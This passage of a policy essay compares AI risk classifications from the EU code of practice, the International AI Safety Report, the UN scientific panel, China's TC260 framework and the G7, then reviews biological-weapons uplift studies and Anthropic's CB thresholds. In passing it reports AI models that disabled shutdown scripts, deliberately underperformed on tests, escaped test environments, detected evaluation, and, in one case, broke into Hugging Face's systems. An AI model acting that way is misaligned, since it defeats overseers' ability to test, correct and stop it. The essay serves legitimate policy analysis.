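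Torchio and Goodger report that companies, particularly foreign ones, opposed strict measures and repeatedly threatened not to sign, and that US officials tried to influence the text. They also cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to the Commission and workshops of its own. The drafters list "provider workshops" as part of the process. None of this shows that a company asked for discrimination to be removed from the list, and the drafters' narrow reading of the Act could have led them to remove it anyway. Experts in the working groups complained that the Commission became much less open from around the third draft, when an explanation of the removal would have been most useful.

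Hugging Face made the most detailed criticism of the categories themselves, arguing that the first draft neglected likely harms in favour of remote ones. It called loss of control "speculative", considered CBRN risks a distant concern, and thought manipulation depended too much on context to be evaluated in a model alone. It found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that they could be measured outside a particular use. It was more worried about ordinary commercial failures on a huge scale, such as a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code.

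Hugging Face also suggested that the list came from the largest developers' existing safety frameworks, which already covered these topics. Those developers would find such categories easy to accept, while smaller companies would struggle to pay for the tests. The second draft partly supports this theory. Its criteria for choosing a risk include "established practice", meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess parts of it. They also include whether developers can assess the risk at all, and whether major international texts recognise it, with the Hiroshima code as the first example. Those criteria favour risks that others have already listed. But discrimination also met them, because researchers had been testing models for bias for years, and it was still on the list in the second draft.

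The criticism that loss of control is speculative has been difficult to maintain since 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's own systems during a test. The point about ordinary failures has held up better. A mass outage would fall under "major accidents" or "critical sectors", but the final code lists both only as examples.

The drafters did not answer these critics by name, but the texts address both objections. The code includes a precautionary principle that applies to the objection that the risks are remote. Under it, companies should consider where models and their use are heading when the science doesn't yet permit a full assessment. On the objection that the list is too short, the drafters wrote in the European Commission's third draft that the absence of a commitment does not absolve a company of its duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks.

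The first reply is sound for CBRN, where waiting for proof could mean waiting for an outbreak. The second is legally correct but offers limited reassurance, because the company that decides whether discrimination is systemic would also have to pay for the tests, and so has little reason to find that it is.

### The code in use

On 2 February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce to help signatories apply the code consistently. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported that the AI Office chairs the taskforce and that the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

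At the taskforce's third meeting, in March, the companies bound by the code were still discussing which cases counted as harmful manipulation, eight months after the code made it a required category. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants discussed how to define realistic scenarios on which developers would base their tests. These might involve chatbots, other applications or widely distributed AI-generated content. Research organisations presented methods, and the members left further work for later.

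The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers a foreign agency that uses a model to write personal messages to two million voters, each playing on the reader's particular fears, because the distortion is strategic and the population is large. It also covers a chatbot that spends weeks persuading one finance minister to distrust the country's statistics office, because a minister is a high-stakes decision-maker.

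A third case is much harder to classify. A companion chatbot flatters lonely users so persistently that thousands stop seeing their friends. Many people are affected, and the influence builds up over long conversations, which the code specifically mentions. But nobody targeted these users, and if the model has only learned that flattery keeps them talking, its behavior may not count as strategic. If the case isn't manipulation, it belongs under public mental health, where the company decides for itself whether the risk is systemic. Torchio and Goodger single out flattering models as a concern because some users' conversations with them have led to delusions and self-harm.

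The scenarios a company considers determine what it tests. A developer that imagines only election campaigns will check whether its model writes persuasive leaflets but may never test conversations longer than a few turns.

The taskforce also discussed the forecasts that signatories have to make of when models will reach higher tiers of risk. One idea was to combine several companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. That works only where the tiers are comparable, but OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, measure automated AI research in quite different ways.

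CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the meeting on 17 July, the AI Office explained how companies can study the use of a model after release and feed the results into their risk assessments. This is especially relevant to manipulation, for which OpenAI had already suggested that such monitoring might work better than pre-release tests.

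Members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which are parts of a company's framework that let it go ahead with more capable models because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. Such a clause could weaken any category on the list. For example, a company might accept a CBRN risk it would otherwise refuse, arguing that the danger already exists. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

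Oversight under the code was largely cooperative until August 2026. When the code appeared, the AI Office promised signatories a year's grace and more lenient treatment. The office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the EU. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

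The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The drafters had asked for a whistleblower channel in July 2025, after their text lost most of its protections for employees who report problems. For a category such as discrimination, the whistleblower channel may matter more than the formal requests, because an employee is well placed to know that a company found a risk and decided not to call it systemic.

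The four specified risks don't bind companies that have not signed the code, so in principle these companies can start again from Article 3(65) and argue about what is "specific" to an advanced model. According to Mätzler, however, the AI Office expects model developers either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the office holds to that, a company that refuses to sign will still have to explain what it has done about CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control.

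## 2024 to 2026: security and child safety at the G7, wider lists at the UN and in China

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) covers all four of the EU code's specified risks but classifies none of them as systemic. It places biological weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Its two systemic risks are AI's effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves, neither of which is among the EU's four.

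Three other lists from 2026 differ at least as much. The UN's scientific panel covered children, culture, inequality between countries and a shared sense of what is real. China's standards committee included foreign export controls in its list. The G7's digital ministers named only a few security risks and dealt with harm to children separately. The mandates and politics of these bodies seem to explain more of the differences than any disagreement about evidence does.

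### Three causes, eight headings

Sorting harms by cause helps show who could prevent them. In malicious use, someone can try to stop the attacker, and in a malfunction, the developer can try to repair the system. A systemic risk may involve neither an attacker nor a fault, as when a translation agency dismisses half its staff because the software works well.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the three causes into eight headings, most of which have some counterpart in the EU code.

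| Cause | Heading in the 2026 edition | Nearest place in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Example only (child sexual abuse material) |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Specified risk |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Specified risk |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Specified risk, as part of CBRN |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Propensity that may give rise to a risk |
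| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Specified risk |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Example only (economic security) |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | Example only (public mental health) |

The first heading covers scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. The last covers people who accept a system's output without checking it, or whose critical thinking weakens because they rely on AI. It also covers companion apps, so it includes the chatbot that flatters lonely users, whether or not anyone can show that its influence was strategic. That chatbot was hard to place under the EU code.

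The two meanings of "systemic" serve different purposes. The EU needed a legal test for which developers have extra duties, so it tied the word to the capabilities of their models. Bengio and colleagues assign no duties, and they warn in a footnote to their report that the AI Act uses the word differently.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives two reasons for narrowing its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed. This dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. The second is that a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN panel.

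The first reason fits loss of control better than it fits some other headings. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-generated media as robust, and a criminal doesn't need a frontier model to clone a voice for a scam. The second reason better explains what they left out. For example, the 2025 edition had a heading on the global divide in AI research, and the UN panel made that divide one of its main subjects.

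### Seven domains at the UN

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). According to a United Nations press release (2026), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

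The panel sorts its findings into seven domains. These are fields of study, and most of them cover benefits as well as harms.

| Domain | A problem the panel discusses there |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Models that detect when someone is testing them |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Medical tools that fail where clinics lack the infrastructure to use them |
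| Economic implications | Gains that go to owners of capital while workers lose out |
| Security, systems and the environment | Cyber-attacks, loss of control, electronic waste |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Mass surveillance, faked recordings of politicians |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Sexual images of children, neglected languages |
| Management, governance and reliability | Human oversight that nobody has defined in measurable terms |

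A single domain can include risks as different as loss of control and water consumption, so an official looking for the most dangerous ones would have to read the whole report. But the panel was preparing evidence for governments, not a checklist for developers. The governments were about to meet in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Inequality between countries appears in most of the domains. The panel argues that access to AI is only part of the problem, because a country that depends on foreign models and data centres may be unable to inspect those models, adapt them or influence their safeguards. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

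Inequality also changes the size of other risks. Safeguards designed for American users may not fit a scam in East Africa that uses a mobile money service and a local language. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text. A tester could usefully ask about inequality under every other heading, as with the chain reaction in the Hiroshima code.

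The panel's discussion of culture starts with language. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and, in text telling patients what they had received intravenously, "antibiotics" to "insecticides".

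In a scheme based on cause, that mistranslation would be an ordinary reliability failure, but the panel connects it with the neglect of whole communities. The two views lead to different remedies. An engineer could fix one medical phrase, but making the system dependable in Tigrinya would take data, money and local speakers.

The panel gives children more attention than any of the international lists of 2023 did. It treats them as holders of rights, including rights to education, expression and protection from sexual abuse, so it warns against banning minors from generative AI altogether. It also notes that many governance frameworks do not explicitly consider children. Its concerns include sexualised deepfakes, talking toys and chatbots that encourage emotional dependence.

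By "shared reality" the panel means the common stock of accepted facts that public debate requires. It names three ways in which AI can damage it:

- epistemic erosion, the gradual loss of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood;
- the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake;
- synthetic consensus, the use of generated content to make an opinion look popular when it is not.

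If a journalist records a minister taking a bribe, the minister could benefit from the liar's dividend by calling the recording a deepfake. No AI has to be involved in that lie, so testing any one model would not reveal it. The Hiroshima code's item on disinformation would not cover it either, because that item concerns false content and the recording is real.

### Why the panel chose these subjects

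The panel explains part of its reasoning. It works from the UN's Global Digital Compact, in which governments linked human oversight of technology to sustainable development and human rights. This scope is wider than that of Bengio and colleagues, who chose to cover frontier risks.

The UN panel's membership plausibly influenced its list of harms, but this is an inference. Eight of the 40 members are from African countries, while the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, have two each. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also nominated experts for the International AI Safety Report, but those experts advised on a text whose writers nearly all work at institutions in North America and Europe. The UN panel's members, who come from every region, write its report themselves.

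Two panel members, Anna Korhonen of Finland and Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates, each co-wrote a study of neglected languages that the panel cites. Another member, Sonia Livingstone of the United Kingdom, is known for her work on children and digital media. Members from poorer countries are more likely to have seen a system fail in a local clinic or language than to have tested an unreleased frontier model.

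Bengio leads one group and jointly chairs the other, and two more panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The same people accepted a short list in February and a long one in July, which suggests that the lists depended heavily on each group's mandate and not only on its members' convictions.

The General Assembly limited the panel's mandate to non-military matters, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons or military chemical and biological technology. It could study a private group's use of a model to make a pathogen, but not the same work by a government weapons laboratory.

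### China's three classes

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, known as TC260, writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Research institutes and companies also took part in the latest release, according to Xinhua's notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the annual updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy.

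The framework is not mandatory, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising products and companies. Chinese developers therefore have more reason to read it than foreign developers do to read a summit declaration.

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* classes it as a text mainly for the private sector. Wen says it concentrated on two classes of risk, those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. It already mentioned that AI might escape human control, as a future ethical risk.

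Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to Wen, it added a third class for knock-on effects, such as those on employment and ethics, along with principles for trustworthy AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version kept the overall structure but refined the classification and added principles for grading risks by seriousness. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

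The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), dates from 14 September 2026 and keeps the three classes:

- Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the software around them. Examples are invented facts, bias, poisoned training data and safeguards that users can strip from open models.
- Application risks come from mistakes, misuse and malicious use. Version 3.0 gives separate treatment to AI agents, to "embodied" AI such as robots, and to the effect of AI on cybersecurity.
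- Knock-on risks affect society, the natural environment, culture and ethics. This class also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

A household robot shows how the classes connect. If its vision system mistakes a hand for a cup, that is an inherent risk. If the robot then crushes the hand while helping an elderly owner, the accident is an application risk. If families come to rely on robots and stop visiting their grandparents, that would be a knock-on effect. TC260 matches each class with its own technical countermeasures.

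The classification works less well for loss of control, which appears in all three classes. Under inherent risks, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed on a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Under application risks, it describes agents that launch cyber-attacks on their own while carrying out a legitimate task. The knock-on class covers the wider danger of AI escaping human control. Preventing loss of control is also one of the framework's five governing principles.

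The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face would fit two of TC260's classes, unexpected behaviour and autonomous cyber-attack. Under the EU code, it would fall under both loss of control and cyber offence. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If engineers could still shut the model down, the break-in alone would not meet that definition.

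TC260 takes loss of control seriously enough to address it across the framework. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether the pace and direction of AI will exceed their ability to foresee and control them. But TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, so it isn't calling for AI development to stop.

Two entries reflect China's politics more than the technology itself. One is the risk that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. TC260 files it under inherent risks, in a group on computing facilities, although the cause would be a decision by the US government rather than a defect in the hardware. Such a cutoff could still stop a Chinese hospital's AI system from working, and the UN panel raises a similar concern about countries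 that depend on foreign computing power.

TC260 is also concerned with illegal output. It objects to attacks that insert malicious instructions partly because they can make a model produce illegal information, which in China can include political speech. Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's focus on information content as unwavering. The UN panel has nearly the opposite concern, that state control of the media could shape what models say through their training data. Both concerns could be classified as "information risks", so two governments could endorse that category even if one censors information the other wants to protect.

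### The G7's declaration of May 2026

G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. Their declaration has four priorities: secure AI, the adoption of AI by businesses, the resilience of the digital sector, and the safety of minors online.

The G7 (2026) ministers cover the risks of AI models in two sentences of the part on secure AI. They recognise that AI may "introduce and be subject to" risks from causes such as design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They add that malicious actors may misuse it for cyber activities and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". The two sentences roughly match the categories of malfunctions and malicious use in the International AI Safety Report, but the ministers' only example of a malfunction is "design flaws".

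Several items from the Hiroshima code are missing: nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, bias, chain reactions and threats to democratic values. Disinformation is now covered only by a passage on detecting AI-generated content so that people cannot use it "to deceive and defraud". That wording fits fake investment adverts better than fake speeches by candidates. The ministers discuss energy use in terms of supply and resilience, without mentioning climate change.

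The code has not changed. The ministers acknowledge the Hiroshima process and praise its revised reporting form, so a company that follows the code should still test for all seven of its risks, including any that the declaration leaves out. But the ministers' emphasis matters because the code is voluntary, and political attention is one of the few pressures on companies to follow it.

The part on minors is far more specific. It covers digital services in general and lists compulsive use, harassment, grooming, self-harm, recruitment by criminal gangs and sexual exploitation. For generative AI, and chatbots in particular, the ministers express concern about intimate images made without consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, pornographic content, and deceptive, violent or coercive interactions.

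This detail makes the section more useful to a tester than the older heading on democratic values, because a company can check whether its chatbot will produce a sexual image of a child or encourage a 13-year-old to meet a stranger. But the declaration treats manipulation mainly as something that happens to minors. A chatbot that spends weeks turning a finance minister against the statistics office is a clear case under the EU code, but has no obvious place in the declaration.

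### Security in London and Washington

The declaration resembles a change the British government made fifteen months earlier, in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

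After the name change, the institute continued to study how people might lose control of advanced AI, a topic outside ordinary security work. It also shares the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with Mila, a Canadian research institute. The first edition of the report prepared after the change no longer covered bias. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for the narrower scope and state that the writers had full discretion over the content, so the omission may not reflect British influence.

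The United States moved in the same direction. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks.

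In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework for AI. *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) quotes the adviser David Sacks, who presented the framework as a response to 50 different state regimes that "threaten to stifle innovation". President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had exempted child safety laws from the federal override it proposed.

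The G7 ministers do not say why they left subjects out in Paris, so any link to British or American policy is an inference, though the fit is close. G7 declarations need every member's agreement, and Washington had removed, or wanted to remove, the missing subjects of bias, disinformation and climate change from its own guidance. London and Washington both still supported the subjects that remain. The White House would also have found the ministers' "pro-innovation approach" easy to accept.

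The wording has shifted in the same direction. The Hiroshima texts of 2023 refer to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, while the 2026 declaration has "secure, responsible and trustworthy". The ministers plan to compare risk assessment methods with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments made several such name changes in under two years, though the changes alone prove little.

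No published explanation settles why the drafters left out nuclear weapons. American policy doesn't explain it, because the Action Plan of 2025 still named them. The drafters may have returned to the White House's wording of July 2023, which also left out nuclear risks, or shared OpenAI's view that a chatbot cannot supply fissile material. They may also have thought that other officials should deal with nuclear weapons, which three G7 members possess.

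The emphasis on children probably owes as much to France as to the United States. France held the G7 presidency, had campaigned at home for tighter limits on children's use of social media, and proposed a new scientific initiative on digital services used by minors. A simpler explanation for the whole declaration is that digital ministers wrote about the subjects in their own portfolios.

### New Delhi and the plans for an international body

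The summit series that began at Bletchley reached New Delhi in February 2026 with the AI Impact Summit. The summit's declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Secure and trusted AI is one of its seven themes, alongside subjects such as access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth. The declaration mentions security and AI's demand for energy and natural resources, but it has no list of dangers comparable to Bletchley's and does not single out weapons or loss of control.

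India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, set out the host government's view in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. For India and the global South, he wrote, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He also called for fair access to computing power and data. A government whose citizens have little access to a technology has good reason to count exclusion among the harms. Vaishnaw did not dismiss severe risks, and praised tests of models and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

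China has gone furthest towards a new international organisation. In July 2026, countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, according to a Chinese industry newsletter, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Geopolitechs expected the organisation to represent China and its allies on AI governance abroad, and the Cyberspace Administration to keep control of domestic rules.

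The organisation's work will probably be much broader than safety. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 calls the organisation a platform for aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. At the same conference in Shanghai, Chinese ministries published an eight-action plan for international cooperation. One action deals with safety governance, and the others include data, affordable computing power, open-source software and training. If the new body follows that plan, risk categories will be a small part of its work.

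The UN panel suggests something more limited, a permanent UN platform where governments, scientists and frontier developers can talk. It argues that existing summits, standards bodies and networks each cover only part of the subject and meet only occasionally. The platform would presumably cover the panel's wide range of subjects, though the panel does not set an agenda for it.

In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from experts convened by the World Internet Conference, recommended that countries coordinate safety evaluations, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, incident reporting and joint response, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. It proposed doing this without a new body.

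The experts also match the response to the type of harm. For harms that are frequent and spread fast, such as a wave of voice-cloning fraud, the priority is quick containment. Effects that build up slowly, for example on employment or education, need long-term monitoring. Where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. This gives cooperating governments a response to each kind of risk even if they disagree about which matters most.

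Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) divides research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control, and the resilience of society. Loss of control is the only danger with its own section under risk assessment. Researchers can divide work this way without first agreeing on a list of harms, because one line of research can address several. Better monitoring of AI agents, for instance, could reveal a cyber-attack, a fraud or a model evading supervision.

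Proposals like these avoid some of the hardest disputes by limiting their scope. The World Internet Conference's experts call military AI an important part of the subject but leave it out, as the UN panel must. Neither group's plans would therefore cover a government that used AI to design a weapon or prepare an attack on another country's power grid.

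## 2023 to 2026: the evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The Hiroshima code puts CBRN weapons first among its seven risks, and the ministers at Seoul put chemical and biological weapons first among severe risks. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that leading developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Despite this agreement, the evidence is mixed, and almost all of it concerns biology.

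### Why the lists start here

The argument about biological weapons begins with severity because a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first victims. Anthropic treats AI-assisted biological attack as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

As an invented example, suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That would add 100 expected deaths a year. The same doubling for an attack that kills 20 people would add 0.002. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so people who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about how large the risk is.

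Very few people who want to commit mass murder know how to make a pathogen, which protects everyone else. Much of the information is on the internet, but it is scattered and often contradictory. A model might also help when an experiment fails, which a web page can't do. Anthropic adds that laboratory equipment and materials have become cheaper and more standard, so the remaining protection depends more on people lacking know-how.

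Drafters also had institutions to build on. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, international inspectors check nuclear material, and many governments have officials who deal with all four kinds of weapon. Negotiators can agree on what counts as nerve gas even when they cannot agree on what counts as disinformation.

When governments agreed on the Hiroshima and Bletchley lists in autumn 2023, they had little evidence beyond this argument. Researchers had shown that a program designed to make molecules less toxic could make them more toxic after trivial changes. Bengio and colleagues still cite this result, but the program was a specialised chemistry tool, not a chatbot. A 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written with the internet alone. The models it tested are long out of date, so the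 result is no guide to current ones.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model's help than with other available means, usually the internet. Researchers look for it in three main ways.

Knowledge tests are the easiest to run. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. However, specialists write the questions in technical language, so a high score doesn't show that a model would help a novice, who may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

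In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, or use it for a harmless project of similar difficulty, and graders assess the results. This is closer to what a capable attacker would do, but it relies on the judgement of a few people.

In one series of controlled trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude Opus 4 and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. Bengio and colleagues appear to mean this work when they report "substantial assistance" in a "real-world uplift study", but "real-world" is an overstatement because the participants only wrote plans.

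*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on a wider range of computer-based work, with some tasks lasting up to 13 hours. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher when working alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

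For one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people without AI did about as well as people with it. An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. It still suggests that part of AI's benefit on other tasks came from helping people find the right material, which matters less to an attacker who already knows the literature.

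### 153 novices in a laboratory

None of this establishes whether AI helps people with physical work. Anthropic's 2024 pilot found no uplift, but it had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

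From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were low-risk stand-ins for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced each one.

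Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

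Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

A null result can mean that AI makes no difference or that the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The estimates still make an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these.

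They set no such limit on later models. Some of the AI group's difficulties came from the models' errors in design work, which better models may avoid. Others came from inexperience with AI, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Poor manual technique may be harder to fix, since a model that knows more biology doesn't improve the user's manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would have made the work harder for everyone.

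The finding most likely to last is that an AI model can do well on tests without making people more successful at practical tasks. The AI group could use o3, which had beaten most experts on virology problems, but they finished the core tasks no more often than people searching the web.

### Biological tools and the burden of proof

Like chatbots, biological AI tools could help people develop weapons. These tools are models trained on biological data, and some can design new proteins or other molecules. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and freely available. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Researchers have also used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus,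 although it infects bacteria, not people.

Biological AI tools used to require specialist skill. AI agents can now operate some of them from plain-language instructions, though there is little research on how much this helps a novice. This combination of agent and tool is difficult for codes of conduct to cover. The EU code, for example, applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so many makers of small biological tools would fall outside it.

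Developers of general-purpose models now strengthen safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. In 2025, OpenAI activated stronger safeguards for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind added protections when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning. Under this practice, a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that a model is safe enough, which is a much stricter standard than adding them only after someone has shown that the model is dangerous.

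Definitive evidence may never be available. Bengio and colleagues point out that a realistic test of whether AI can help with a weapon could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, and developers withhold some results because publishing them could help an attacker.

### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help with known weapons, and the higher CB-2 if it can replace the experts needed for novel ones. Anthropic has repeatedly judged its strongest models of 2026 to be above CB-1 but below CB-2.

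In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same judgement on Claude Opus 5 in July and later, "with some uncertainty", on Mythos 5.1. In September, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* again treated a new model as having reached the lower threshold.

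Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two test scenarios, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the model did not supply an expert's judgement. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about how new its ideas were.

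Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, and doubted that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, raises a related concern. It describes Anthropic's conclusion on that earlier model as resting mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic and technical advice during red-teaming. If a later model gave good advice, little other evidence would remain for keeping it below the threshold.

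The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the older wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, because a model can help a team of experts considerably without replacing any of them. Mythos 5, as Anthropic described it in June, would arguably have met the older threshold.

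*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels below the main thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes. This would fit what developers already do. Anthropic, for example, introduced protections against novel weapons although it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2.

The focus of concern has moved from novices to experts. The Hiroshima code refers to lower barriers for non-state actors, and most trials have tested novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's 2025 models as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but no longer gives that assurance for current models. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether novices or experts gain more, a question that a trial of undergraduates can't settle.

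### Four weapons under one label

The EU code requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and accidents as one risk, but the public evidence varies widely across the four categories.

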